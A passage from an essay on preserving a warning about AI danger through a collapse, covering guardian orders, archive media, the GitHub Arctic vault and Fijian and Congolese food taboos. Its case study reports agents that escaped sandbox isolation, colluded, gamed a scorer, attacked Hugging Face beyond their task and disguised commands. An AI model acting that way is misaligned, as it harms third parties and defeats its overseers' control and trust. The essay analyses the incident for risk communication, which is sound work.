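Canadian engineers already have a ceremony of this sort. Since 1925, new engineers have taken an obligation written by Rudyard Kipling and received an iron ring to remind them of their duty to do good work. Many believe that the first rings were made from the wreckage of the Quebec Bridge, which collapsed during construction in 1907. The story is false, but the ring reminds people that bad engineering can kill. The ceremony is weak evidence that an AI ritual would work, since nobody has shown that the ring makes bridges safer, and the ceremony is only about a century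 old.

The guardians could teach everybody the story of the disaster and the rule against repeating it. Students who stayed longer would learn why the founders believed it had happened, which parts of that explanation were guesses, and what early signs to look for. The guardians should teach all this openly, because secrecy would give them power and leave fewer people able to correct them. Every 25 years or so they could rewrite the text in current language, but they should keep all the older versions so that each translator could spot earlier mistakes instead of inheriting them.

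**How they would check that people still understood the warning.** Reciting the warning word for word, as students of the Vedas do with their texts, would show only that a student had memorized it. A better test would describe an unfamiliar machine and ask whether the warning applied to it, and why. Teachers from another house of the order could set the questions, so that no school tested its own students.

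Students could also build a simple machine that learns. In 1961 the British computer scientist Donald Michie made one out of about 300 matchboxes that learned to play noughts and crosses. Each box represented a position on the board and contained coloured beads, with one colour for each possible move. Michie shook the box for the current position and played the move matching the bead that came out. When the machine won, he added beads in the colours it had played, and when it lost, he took beads away, so good moves gradually became more likely.

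The machine needs no electricity, and each generation could make a new one, much as the carpenters do at Ise. Students could reward it for taking corners instead of winning, and it would learn to take corners even when that lost the game. The demonstration would show them how a machine can learn something its makers did not intend, and they would remember it better than a definition. It would not show why a very capable system could be dangerous, or how to control one. It would also pass on the basic idea of machine learning, though in a form very far from advanced AI.

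### How the guardians could fail

The order could die out. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect in the United States, had several thousand members in the mid-19th century and have only a handful now. An AI order could lose its recruits to better-paid work, or a ruler could close its schools. Having several houses would help. If each of five houses had an independent 26 percent chance of lasting 300 years, the chance that at least one would survive would be 1 − 0.74⁵, or about 78 percent. Houses in the same region would face the same wars and epidemics, so the real figure would be lower.

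The guardians could also survive but forget their purpose. In Walter M. Miller's novel *A Canticle for Leibowitz*, monks spend centuries after a nuclear war copying scientific papers they can't understand. Other people eventually learn to use such knowledge, and the rebuilt civilization fights another nuclear war. Fogbank is a real case of an organization losing important knowledge in a couple of decades. An order might not need its warning for 300 years, so without tests and demonstrations nobody would notice that its members had stopped understanding it.

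The most dangerous guardians would be those who understood AI well and decided to build it. Some might want power. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked on uranium enrichment equipment for a Dutch contractor, took designs home to Pakistan in the 1970s and later supplied the technology to other countries. Others might have better motives. People who said they were worried about dangerous AI founded both OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that now build the most advanced systems. Guardians who saw that a careless rival was close to building AI could conclude that they had a duty to build it first.

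Extra houses would make this danger worse. Suppose each surviving house had a 5 percent chance of trying to build advanced AI once it became possible. With the same 26 percent chance of survival, founding 20 houses instead of five would raise the chance that at least one survived from 78 percent to more than 99 percent, but it would raise the chance that at least one house survived and tried to build advanced AI from about 6 percent to 23 percent. The 5 percent figure is invented, and the calculation again assumes that the houses act independently.

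The guardians could reduce the risk by keeping only the story, the rule and the reasons, and leaving detailed knowledge of how to build AI to others or letting it be lost. Outsiders could also inspect the houses and have a say in who ran them, which Sebeok's self-selecting priesthood would not have allowed. Neither precaution would help much if the whole society wanted AI, because the guardians would be among the most useful people it could hire.

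## What could written archives carry across a collapse?

Unlike an order of guardians, an archive needs no recruits and has no members whom a company could hire to build AI. It can also hold far more than people could memorize or carve on a stone. But nearly everything people have written about AI exists as digital files, and most of those would be unreadable within a few decades of a collapse.

### How the digital record would disappear

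Solid-state drives, the kind in most laptops, store data as trapped electric charges that leak away when the drive has no power, so an ordinary drive may start to lose data after a few years without it. Hard disks store data magnetically and keep it for longer, but after decades of disuse they often need specialist work in a dust-free room before they will spin safely.

Even in good times, digital files last only because people keep moving them to new machines. According to Momméja's *Time, bits, and nickel* (2024), staff at the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that saves copies of web pages, replaced 2,453 drives in 2015, or nearly seven a day. In 2016 the average drive there had been running for little more than two years, and the oldest for less than seven.

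A drive that survived might still be useless. To run an old AI model, people would need working chips of the right kind, an operating system and a set of other programs, many of which work only with particular versions of one another. Someone who had the model weights without the matching code would not know how to combine the weights. Some expensive systems also won't start until they have checked their licence with a distant server, which would have stopped running long before.

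If people regained today's technology in less than a century, books and some hardware might still be usable. Books need no equipment to read, and specialized drives can survive harsher conditions than ordinary ones. Digital files are also easy to copy, so a few gigabytes of research papers could pass from one device to another for as long as any computers worked. Survivors would have good reason to keep copying them, because anyone who recovered the old science first could become rich.

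Books could also last through the recoveries in Blanco and colleagues' simulations, which took roughly 180 to 525 years, but storage hardware almost certainly could not. Copying files from device to device preserves them only if people keep doing it. The carpenters at Ise resumed rebuilding their shrine after a gap of more than 120 years, but if people stopped copying drives for that long, they would probably find nothing left to copy. A warning therefore needs a medium that stays readable after centuries of neglect.

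### Paper, metal, clay, film and glass

| Medium | Expected lifetime | Capacity | What a reader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid-free paper | 500 years or more in good conditions | About 3,000 characters a page | Eyesight |
| Microfilm | Centuries in good conditions | Up to a few thousand pages a reel | A magnifier and a light |
| Etched nickel | 2,000 to 10,000 years | 14,000 pages on a disk 8 cm wide | A microscope |
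| Ceramic tablets | Thousands of years | Up to about 5 million characters a tablet | A magnifier for the smallest print |
| Digital archival film | 1,000 years | About 113 gigabytes a reel | A scanner and a computer |
| Laser-written glass | 10,000 years or more | 2 to 4.8 terabytes a piece | A microscope, a camera, a computer and machine learning |

Only paper and ceramics have a long track record. Libraries hold paper books more than 500 years old, and clay tablets from Mesopotamia have lasted over 4,000 years. The lifetimes claimed for other media are forecasts, mostly from people who make or promote those media. The type of paper also matters, because acid left over from cheap manufacturing made many 19th- and 20th-century books brittle.

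The nickel disk in the table is the Rosetta Disk, finished in 2008 by the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking. Steel would be cheaper, but it slowly corrodes. A reader commenting on A_donor's *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* pointed out that losing a millimetre of steel hardly matters in a thick beam but would erase letters a tenth of a millimetre deep. The same reader found no open-air study of stainless steel lasting more than 10 years. Expensive metals resist corrosion better, but people tend to melt them down.

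Ceramics do not rust, and nobody wants to melt them down. Memory of Mankind, a project in an Austrian salt mine, chose ceramic tablets because they last much longer than digital systems (Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb, *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, 2022).

Glass is forecast to last longer than any other digital storage medium. Microsoft's Project Silica uses extremely short laser pulses to make hundreds of layers of tiny marks inside a piece of glass 2 millimetres thick. According to Microsoft Research's *Project Silica’s advances in glass storage technology*, the method now works in borosilicate glass, which is used in oven doors, as well as in more expensive fused silica. A piece of the cheaper glass holds 2 terabytes, compared with 4.8 for fused silica.

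The estimate of 10,000 years comes from accelerated ageing. Researchers heat the glass, measure how fast the marks fade and work out how slowly they would fade at room temperature. The usual formula for this is the Arrhenius equation:

k = A e^(−E/RT)

Here k is the rate of fading, T is the absolute temperature, E is the energy the change requires, R is the gas constant, and A is a constant for the material. Because T is inside the exponent, a moderate drop in temperature can greatly slow the fading. The method assumes that the same process causes the damage in the oven and on the shelf, and it doesn't account for the chance that somebody breaks the glass.

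For survivors, reading the glass would be a bigger problem than how long it lasts. The marks blur into one another under the microscope, and Microsoft uses a machine-learning model to tell them apart. People who had to read it the same way would already have rediscovered machine learning. The warning might still reach them in time to avoid advanced AI, but it could not have influenced their decision to start developing machine learning. The equipment is also hard to buy. *Project Silica* (Black, 2026) reports that the research ended in 2025 and that commercial use now depends only on the laser.

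Capacity also limits what each medium could pass on. A 300-page explanation of what went wrong takes up about a megabyte and would fit on any of them, if necessary over several tablets. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which would fill one piece of borosilicate glass or about 18 reels of archival film. Printed on paper at 500 weights to the page, it would take 2 billion pages. Paper can carry a warning, and even a description of how AI works, but hardly a finished modern AI.

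### The AI code under an Arctic mountain

Some of the knowledge needed to build AI is already in an archive meant to last 1,000 years. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, copied its active public projects on 2 February 2020 and stored the copy in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic. The copy takes up 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film.

GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* describes a snapshot that included every public project changed since 13 November 2019. The snapshot also included projects changed in the previous year that had at least one "star", a user's mark of approval, and all projects with 250 stars or more.

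By that rule, the vault should contain the main tools that people used to build AI in 2020. VentureBeat's *GitHub launches Arctic Code Vault to preserve open source software* (2019) gives TensorFlow, Google's software for designing and training neural networks, as an example of what GitHub planned to store. GitHub's *The State of the Octoverse* (2019) ranks TensorFlow among the projects with the most contributions in 2018, and its rival PyTorch among the fastest growing. Owners could opt out of the vault, but the owners of such widely shared software had no obvious reason to.

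The vault very probably also holds the code for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in stages during 2019. The file list in OpenAI's *gpt-2* shows changes on 26 November 2019 and 4 January 2020, both within the period GitHub covered. GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of neural network used in most of today's language models, so a reader could learn the basic design from the code. The weights are probably missing. In an early copy of the project, *gpt-2*, users had to download them separately, so GitHub would not have copied them with the code.

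The archive may hold complete copies of smaller models. GitHub dropped large non-text files from most projects but kept them for those with at least 250 stars, although its *FAQ* allows for exceptions for very large projects.

The snapshot has serious gaps as a guide to building advanced AI. It predates GPT-3 and every chatbot based on it, and it contains only public code, whereas AI companies keep much of theirs private. GitHub also saved only the latest version of each project, without the discussions of what had gone wrong, so a future engineer could see what worked in early 2020 but would miss most of the mistakes made along the way.

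In 2022 GitHub added the Tech Tree to the vault. It is a collection of works about computers and the technologies behind them, including semiconductors. GitHub (2020) had suggested that the collection might help people build computers again. According to GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed*, the vault now also has the full text of Wikipedia in five languages and a copy of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions.

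Wikipedia already had an article on the existential risk from advanced AI in 2020, so the vault probably contains some warning. But it is one article among millions, and nobody has placed it where people would see it before reading the TensorFlow code. Much of the alignment research that could explain the danger appeared after the snapshot, in papers and on discussion sites. GitHub planned to review the vault every five years and perhaps take another snapshot, which would contain far more AI code.

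Most of the code is compressed and stored in patterns like QR codes. The vault's own guide, quoted in *Buried GitHub archival storage to last 1,000 years* (Grad, 2020), describes decoding without a computer as possible in theory but "very tedious and difficult". Each frame of the film has 8.8 million pixels. A person copying one pixel a second, eight hours a day, would need about ten months for a single frame and would then have to decompress it. In practice, nobody could use the code without already having a computer. Most of the Tech Tree would be readable much earlier, because GitHub stored it mainly as ordinary text.

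### How many copies would be enough

Medieval literature shows that a text can survive even when most of its copies are lost. In *Forgotten Books* (2022), Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues estimated how many medieval stories of knights and heroes in six European languages had disappeared. They used a method from ecology, in which the number of species seen only once or twice is used to estimate how many were missed.

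Let f₁ be the number of works that survive in exactly one manuscript and f₂ the number that survive in exactly two. The method estimates the number of lost works as roughly:

lost works ≈ f₁² / (2f₂)

If 100 works survived in one manuscript each and 50 in two, for example, the estimate would be 100² / (2 × 50) = 100 lost works. The reasoning is that if many works survive in only one manuscript, many others have probably been lost.

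Kestemont and colleagues estimated that about 68 percent of the works survive, but only about 9 percent of the manuscripts. The method estimates minimum losses, so the true survival rates could be lower. The estimated survival rate for works ranged from less than 40 percent in English to about 81 percent in Irish.

By these estimates, about 1,170 works once existed in some 40,600 manuscripts, an average of about 35 each. If every work had 35 manuscripts, and each manuscript had an independent 9 percent chance of surviving, about 96 percent of the works would still exist. The real figure is much lower, at least partly because popular stories had many copies and others had very few. An archive of AI warnings could similarly lose the research behind a famous book if people made hundreds of copies of the book but only one of the research.

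The chance that at least one of n independent copies survives is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose each copy of a book about AI had a 1 percent chance of lasting 500 years, independent of the other copies. Ten copies would give about a 10 percent chance that at least one survived, 100 copies about 63 percent, and 300 copies about 95 percent (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Printing 300 books costs far less than building a granite monument, so paper is a good choice even though each book is fragile.

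The calculation fails if the same event can destroy many copies. If people kept the 300 books in 30 libraries, and all ten books in a library survived or burned together, the chance that at least one book survived would fall from 95 percent to about 26 percent. If the books' fates were otherwise independent, but there was a 20 percent chance of an event that destroyed every copy, the chance would be about 76 percent, and extra copies could not raise it above 80 percent.

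Several things could destroy copies everywhere. Survivors might burn books for heat, or later rulers might ban all writing about thinking machines. A fault in the paper could ruin the whole edition. During an AI catastrophe, a hostile system could also delete or alter every copy it could reach through a network, but it would find it much harder to locate books in thousands of private houses. Making copies from several materials and storing them in several countries would therefore help more than printing another 300 books to keep in the same places.

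GitHub's *Greatest Hits* describes film copies of more than 17,000 software projects in libraries in Oxford, Alexandria and Stanford. Most of the projects were chosen because they are popular or because other software depends on them, so TensorFlow and PyTorch are probably included. The tools for building AI may therefore have better backups than the research on its dangers.

### Backup kits, havens and the Moon

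In 2022, a donor proposed preserving existing alignment research in "alignment backup kits". Small grants would pay people around the world to put the kits in secure places. A basic kit would hold only work from before the collapse, while an advanced one would also include equipment for adding new work long afterwards.

A_donor hoped to archive a collection of alignment research that EleutherAI, a group of volunteer AI researchers, was putting together to train language models. The plan combined several media, including paper, which would be readable without equipment, and CDs, which might last 50 years and would let researchers search the collection for as long as their computers worked.

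The plan also included havens where alignment researchers could live and continue their work. Organizers would buy the land and move some residents in before any disaster, list the researchers to bring, and arrange transport for them. The residents would need to produce more food than they ate, so that some of them could spend their time on research. A donor admitted that a haven would have to turn people away or risk failing altogether.

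Researchers in a haven could answer questions about what they had written, which an archive can't do. But a haven, like the order of guardians, would soon depend on people who had never used a working AI. Its members might also struggle to turn away hungry neighbours in order to feed researchers.

In the comments, one reader argued that a collapse might improve the odds of surviving AI, because building AI takes more money than studying alignment, so a shortage of money would slow it more. Another asked whether somebody who believed this might try to cause a collapse. The risk seems small, but it is a good reason for people running such a project to say plainly that they are preparing for disasters and do not welcome them.

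There is little sign that anyone has carried out the plan on a large scale, although A_donor warned that work on the havens might stay private. In December 2025, people discussing the problem online were still asking whether somebody should print AI safety papers and store them safely. One of them had made a downloadable collection but had not updated it for a couple of years. One small charity could afford to print and store a few hundred copies of a good selection.

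Ezell and colleagues would put a general archive on the Moon, out of reach of most disasters on Earth. People at a lunar base would look after it, and lasers would send it new data, including a record of the disaster as it unfolded. Ezell and colleagues allow roughly 145 terabytes for all books and journal articles, which would take about three weeks to send at the 622 megabits a second they assume. But NASA reached that speed in 2013 only from lunar orbit to Earth. From Earth to lunar orbit, it reached about 20 megabits a second, and at that speed the transfer would take nearly two years.

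The plan doesn't need a medium that lasts for centuries, because the settlers could maintain and replace the equipment. But nobody lives on the Moon yet, and Ezell and colleagues accept that the settlers would have to manage without supplies from Earth. A hostile AI could also try to attack the archive through the laser link.

A simpler lunar archive already exists. Momméja reports that in February 2024 a lander delivered the Lunar Library, a set of thin nickel sheets etched with Wikipedia articles, books and material from the Rosetta Disk. No network reaches the sheets, so no AI could alter them remotely. But survivors on Earth couldn't read them until they had rebuilt a space programme, and by then they would probably have computers too.

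### Finding an archive and reading it

Ezell and colleagues point out that survivors who did not know about an archive might take a long time to find it. In the early 11th century, somebody sealed tens of thousands of manuscripts in a cave near Dunhuang in western China. They were still in good condition when a caretaker found them by chance in 1900. A warning about AI that went undiscovered for 900 years could easily come too late.

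The Svalbard vault may be even harder to find, since it lies deep inside an Arctic mountain that few survivors would have reason to visit. In its account of the vault, GitHub worries less about whether the film will last than about whether anyone will "know or care enough" to use it. On the advice of the Long Now Foundation's director, GitHub put the reels in a decorated steel vault so that people would see at once that they mattered. Some WIPP experts similarly advised building a monument people would admire, but the vault's decoration can help only visitors who have already reached the right chamber of the mine.

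Memory of Mankind handles this better by giving contributors small ceramic tokens engraved with a map of the archive's location, which spreads the clues across many countries. An archive about AI danger could do the same, or print the locations of the other copies in every book. Ordinary libraries may be the best places to keep copies, because people rebuilding a society would look there for books on farming and medicine long before they were interested in computers.

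Readers would then have to understand the language. Every reel in the Svalbard vault has a guide in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish. The Rosetta Disk has material in 1,500 languages, including translations of the same texts, word lists and notes on grammar. If any of those languages survived, scholars could use it to work out others.

Technical words would confuse later readers more than grammar would. In machine learning, "loss" is a number that measures a model's errors, and training tries to make it smaller. Someone who knew English but not the technical meaning might read "the loss fell sharply after the second week" as good news about money or deaths. "Reward" and "agent" could be misread in the same way, and a dictionary of ordinary English would seem to confirm the mistake.

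In Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree*, Jon Evans, who founded GitHub's archive programme, explains that the Tech Tree consists almost entirely of existing works, none of them written for unknown readers far in the future. Alignment papers have the same limitation, because researchers write them for colleagues who know what a neural network is. Somebody would have to write a new introduction for people who had never seen a computer, with a definition and a drawing or worked example for each important term. A good test would be to give it to teenagers who know nothing about machine learning and ask them to explain it back.

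## What should the warning say, and why would anyone heed it?

Readers who have never seen a computer can't picture the danger of AI from a glossary that defines machine-learning terms such as "loss". People who know nothing of tsunamis still know that water can drown them, and they can understand plutonium as another poison, but they know of nothing similar to AI. A writer might compare it to a servant, a spirit or a clockwork toy, but readers would wrongly conclude that kindness will keep it loyal, that a priest can banish it, or that it does only what its maker built into it.

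A trained animal is a closer comparison. According to a newspaper story from 1908, people near Paris gave a dog a steak for pulling a child out of the Seine, and the dog began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. The story may be exaggerated, but anyone who has kept a dog can understand it. The owners wanted children to be safe, but the dog learned only that rescues brought meat. A misaligned AI can arise in much the same way. The comparison doesn't convey the scale of the danger, which is that an AI could threaten a whole civilization.

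### A ban, a limit or a letter for later

The shortest warning would ban a thing by name: "Do not build thinking machines." Anyone can repeat it, and it mentions no method that could go out of date. But people could interpret "thinking" too broadly or too narrowly. A strict teacher might apply it to mechanical calculators, and the ban would look foolish once merchants had used them for years without harm. An engineer with a real AI could argue that it does not think because it only predicts the next word in a text, which is roughly what language models are first trained to do.

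A second kind of warning would ban steps that an inspector could recognize, such as training a machine with more than a set amount of calculation. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 set such a limit at 10²⁵ calculations, above which it presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". That number would mean nothing to people without computers, since someone doing one sum a second would need about 300 million billion years to reach it. The warning would have to use something people could count or measure, such as the electricity a building consumes. Builders could get round the rule by spreading the work over many buildings or using a method that needed less calculation. Those who stayed just below the limit might even take the warning as approval of their project.

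The third option is a letter for people who already have certain machines: "Read this when a machine you have trained can hold a conversation." Nobody has to act on it before then, but its writer has to choose the right moment. By 1959 the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel had a program that learned to play draughts better than he did. If the letter had been tied to that achievement, people would have read it 67 years before OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026. If it had been tied to conversation on almost any subject, they would have read it in late 2022, less than four years before the attack.

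Sealing the letter would be pointless, since people would take a sealed box for treasure and open it. It would be better to leave it open and address each chapter to a different stage. Secrecy is a harder problem, because a laboratory could have the machine described in the letter for months before anyone else knew, and it would have the least reason to announce that the stage had been reached. The early chapters should therefore be tied to events the public would notice, such as a machine beating a champion at a popular game.

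### One incident at three lengths

The July 2026 attack was on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. The attackers were agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. No collapse followed, and investigators had far more evidence than survivors of a catastrophe could hope for, so it is an easy test of what a warning can convey. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' behaviour for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. A technical account based on their findings might read:

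In July 2026 the company OpenAI tested AI models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated in its own sandbox. To pass, an agent had to break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called the flag. Some exercises were unintentionally impossible. Agents that were stuck found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents joined this message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce every flag. They kept going because they expected the scoring to include a check of their transcripts that would fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw, but OpenAI had never set up such a check. One agent handed out work to hundreds of others, and some agents ruined their own tests to gather information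 for the group. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although their written reasoning shows they knew this was outside their task. In at least 96 of some 1,300 transcripts, agents disguised commands.

This version gives an engineer something to work with because it names the conditions that came together: impossible tasks, a shared channel and a reward for passing. But it is only about 200 words long, while the full report runs to 91 pages, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It mentions that agents disguised their commands but leaves out whom they were trying to fool, which could badly mislead readers, who will assume the agents were hiding from people. According to Greenblatt's short summary under the same title (2026), the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer and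 only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. Words such as "sandbox" and "flag" would also need a glossary.

For people who can read but have no computers, a paragraph might say:

> We built machines that learned from examples, as a dog learns from rewards, and that could work for days without a person guiding them. Their builders once gave many of these machines tests and kept them apart so they could not help one another. Some of the tests were impossible to pass honestly. The machines found a way to pass notes and divided the work among themselves. Hundreds of them broke into a stranger's storehouse to find out how the examiners gave marks, knowing this was not part of the test. The builders did not know it was happening.

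Anyone could retell this story, but it leaves out the strangest fact in the case, that the agents spent days trying to beat a check that did not exist. Listeners would also think that all the machines joined in, when most of the tens of thousands never used the message board. After a few retellings, they would probably take the storehouse and the notes literally and picture metal men creeping about at night, so they would have no reason to worry about a machine that never moved.

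One sentence leaves room for only the lesson:

> A machine that learns may cheat to reach the goal you give it, and many such machines may cheat together.

This is short enough for a lullaby or a stone, but it includes no evidence or instructions. A ruler might even find the second half attractive, since machines that cooperate without orders sound useful. The three versions would work best together, with the sentence leading to the paragraph and the paragraph to the technical account, like the message levels planned for nuclear waste.

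### Would survivors know what had happened?

All three versions depend on somebody having worked out the truth, which was difficult even with the records intact. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI first said the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the test. About a month later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the scorer worked. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

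The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing. They had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had blocked access to it. They never found out why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July.

Survivors of a collapse would have no transcripts and perhaps no electricity, and a hostile AI might have falsified whatever records were left. They could still describe what they saw and heard, such as the day the power failed and the orders over the radio. Their warning should separate these observations from their guesses about the cause, so that a later reader who knew more about AI could correct the guesses without discarding the observations.

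### Which cause should it name?

In the one-sentence version, the machines' goals are to blame, but the same facts would support "Never give a learning machine a test it cannot pass" or "Never let the builders be the only ones watching." Readers on the forum LessWrong argued for all three in response to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. Some saw the ruthless pursuit of a dull goal, which people worried about misaligned AI had long predicted. One blamed the test, ExploitGym, and wanted developers to stop using it. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of its target programs were impossible to break in the intended way. Another was more concerned that OpenAI could remove passages from the investigators' report, and wanted laws requiring companies to accept outside investigations after serious incidents.

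The investigation couldn't settle the argument because its agreed questions left out how the behaviour had arisen in training and how good OpenAI's safeguards were. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security alone will not prevent similar incidents, which counts against treating this one purely as a security failure.

Experts disagree about what makes AI dangerous. Some think the main problem is that nobody knows how to give a very capable system the right goals. Others blame competition, since a developer that stops to fix a fault may lose its lead to one that does not. Still others expect the trouble to come from people connecting barely tested systems to things that matter. These explanations can all be true, but they call for different remedies.

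A warning that named only one cause would reassure anyone who thought they had dealt with that cause. A conqueror with no rivals left could read that competition had ruined the old world and conclude that it was now safe to build AI. Careful engineers could draw the same conclusion from a story about carelessness. If the warning named several causes, each reader might remember only the one that applied to somebody else, because people tend to pass on the parts that suit them, as the triclosan experiments showed. The writers could reduce this risk by turning the causes into questions that builders must answer together: how do you know what the AI will try to do, who could make you hurry, and who outside your group can stop you? The writers should also admit that they disagreed.

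### Fish taboos in Fiji

If nobody can agree on the reasons, the warning might work better if it gave only a rule. Some rules protect people who can't explain them. On Yasawa Island in Fiji, women avoid certain sea creatures while pregnant or breastfeeding. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) examines this taboo in three villages where reef fish are the main source of protein. The fish can carry ciguatera, a poison that comes from microscopic organisms on the reef and builds up in large predators. It can harm a fetus and pass into breast milk. Of 60 adults chosen at random, 58 percent had been poisoned by fish at least once.

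Henrich and Henrich asked mothers about 17 kinds of food. More than 87 percent said that the toxic items on the list, moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark and sea turtle, were forbidden in pregnancy. They then interviewed 75 women about 269 pregnancies and found that the rate of fish poisoning was 7 percent a year when the women were neither pregnant nor breastfeeding. It was 4.8 percent in the last 28 weeks of pregnancy (about 30 percent lower) and 2.7 percent during breastfeeding (about 60 percent lower). The rate for pregnancy as a whole was 4.3 percent, lower than in the last 28 weeks, probably because many women with morning sickness can't bear the smell of any fish.

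Most of the women had learned the taboos from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law, and some from elders or women known for their wisdom. Hardly any had learned them from their own experience. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, on a later book by Joseph Henrich, says the women did not really know why they avoided shark and, when anthropologists pressed them, decided that eating it would cause their babies to be born with shark skin. An anthropologist had recorded similar taboos, under the same Fijian name, at the other end of the country in the early 1930s, so the custom had probably lasted for at least 70 years.

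The study does not prove that the taboos prevented the poisoning. Nearly every woman kept them, so there was no group of rule-breakers to compare with, and Henrich and Henrich accept that women may eat differently at these times for other reasons. The figures also rely on women's memories of illnesses that could have happened years earlier.

Even if the taboos work, a ban on AI could not develop as they did. Fish poisoning is common and usually survivable, so over generations people could copy the women whose families stayed healthy. A rule about AI would have to be correct from the start, because people would be working from a single disaster, without a series of smaller ones to help them correct it.

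The taboos also weakened when they became harder to keep. Breastfeeding makes women hungrier. In *Adaptive Taboos*, the supplement to the study, the share who reported a taboo on shark fell from 87 percent in pregnancy to 52 percent during breastfeeding, and the share for turtle fell from 90 to 30 percent. Henrich and Henrich suggest that women dropped the taboos on the least poisonous foods first, but people under pressure to relax a ban on AI could not count on giving up the least important part first.

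Some women extended the ban to harmless freshwater eels, which look like morays. For the other foods, these women gave the usual answer 87 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for everyone else. Perhaps they had learned the rules less thoroughly and guessed the rest from resemblance. A ban on thinking machines could spread to calculators and automatic looms in the same way, which would make it harder to keep and easier to mock.

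### The road to Kinshasa

Cassava growers in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, show what can happen when a protective rule begins to cost money. Bitter cassava roots contain compounds that release cyanide, and soaking the roots for several nights removes most of them. In *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire*, Banea, Poulter and Rosling describe villages in the Bandundu region where women used to soak the roots for four or five nights. In 1975 a new highway to the capital, Kinshasa, brought traders with lorries, and women began to cut the soaking to two nights, or even one. Some members of their families developed konzo, a disease that permanently paralyses both legs.

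Of 50 women interviewed, 58 percent said they took shortcuts to sell more cassava and 28 percent said they did it to save time. They knew that eating cassava prepared this way could cause dizziness and vomiting within hours, and health workers had told them about the suspected link with konzo. The women had at least part of the explanation but were too poor to act on it, so this is weak evidence that people drop rules because nobody has explained them.

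In neighbouring Bas-Zaire, all 20 women interviewed soaked their roots for at least four nights, which they considered the absolute minimum. The Bandundu women judged when roots were ready by signs such as floating and bubbles, and none mentioned a minimum time. A number is harder to reinterpret than a sign, which favours a limit that people can count. But Banea and colleagues give more weight to economic and practical reasons. Bas-Zaire was less poor, and its staple dish required soft, well-soaked roots, so a shorter soak would have spoiled it.

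Common sense was a bad guide to which shortcuts were dangerous. The researchers had village women make flour by three quick methods. Small pieces from roots soaked for one night ended up with 26 milligrams of cyanide equivalent per kilogram, while similar pieces from roots soaked for two nights had 185. The safe level is 10. The roots soaked for longer were softer, so the pieces dried fast, and drying stopped the chemical breakdown too early. Engineers who kept most of an old AI safety procedure but dropped one tedious step might misjudge the remaining protection just as badly.

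A useful technology can also spread without the practices that made it safe. Slate Star Codex quotes Henrich's account of how the Portuguese took cassava from South America to West Africa in the early 17th century, but not the local methods of preparing it. Cyanide poisoning from cassava is still a problem in Africa hundreds of years later. Europeans also adopted maize without the Mexican practice of soaking it in an alkaline solution, and about three million Americans eventually fell ill from the resulting vitamin deficiency. The software in the Svalbard vault could similarly reach later engineers without the research on its dangers.

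A ban on AI would be easy to obey while nobody could build AI. Then, within perhaps a few decades, obeying it would mean giving up a fortune, just as the highway suddenly made long soaking expensive. People would ask what the rule was for, and "our ancestors forbade it" would be a weak answer, because many old rules turn out to be pointless. *Food Taboos and Cultural Beliefs Influence Food Choice and Dietary Preferences* reports that pregnant women in part of South Africa avoid fish, potatoes and peaches, with no established link to the harms they fear. In Uganda, older women quoted in *Unravelling taboos and cultural beliefs associated with hidden hunger* remembered when women could not eat mudfish or chicken, which they now eat freely.

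Reasons may not be enough either, as Bandundu shows, so the warning should also be made easier to obey. In *Control of konzo in DRC using the wetting method on cassava flour*, Banea, Nahimana and colleagues describe teaching a village to wet the flour after grinding, which lets the cyanide escape. The women accepted the method willingly, and cyanide in the flour fell below 10 parts per million. An AI warning could likewise describe kinds of AI that had done little harm, such as programs that read X-rays or forecast the weather, so that people could have some of the benefits without the most dangerous systems. It would then have to explain how to tell the safe kinds from the dangerous ones, which its writers might not know.

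### Why anyone would believe it

People in a rebuilt society might take the account for one more myth about an earlier age that overreached. Even readers who accepted that the text was old might suspect that priests were using it to keep their influence. Others might suspect that a rival country had forged it to slow their technological progress. Matching copies from several countries would make forgery seem less likely, but they would not show that the writers had been right.

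Readers would be more likely to heed a warning that made predictions they could check. It might say that a small machine rewarded for points will often find a way to score them without doing the job, and then that more capable machines, given an impossible task and a way to communicate, may cheat together. A reader who had watched the first prediction come true would have some reason to take the second seriously. The warning should make only a few such predictions, because a later form of AI might behave differently and one clear failure could discredit the rest.

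The warning should also admit that AI was useful. If it described only harm, readers would stop trusting it as soon as they built something that helped them. But an honest account would advertise the technology too. Suppose a government weighs up an AI project like this:

V = w[(1 − r)b − rL] − c

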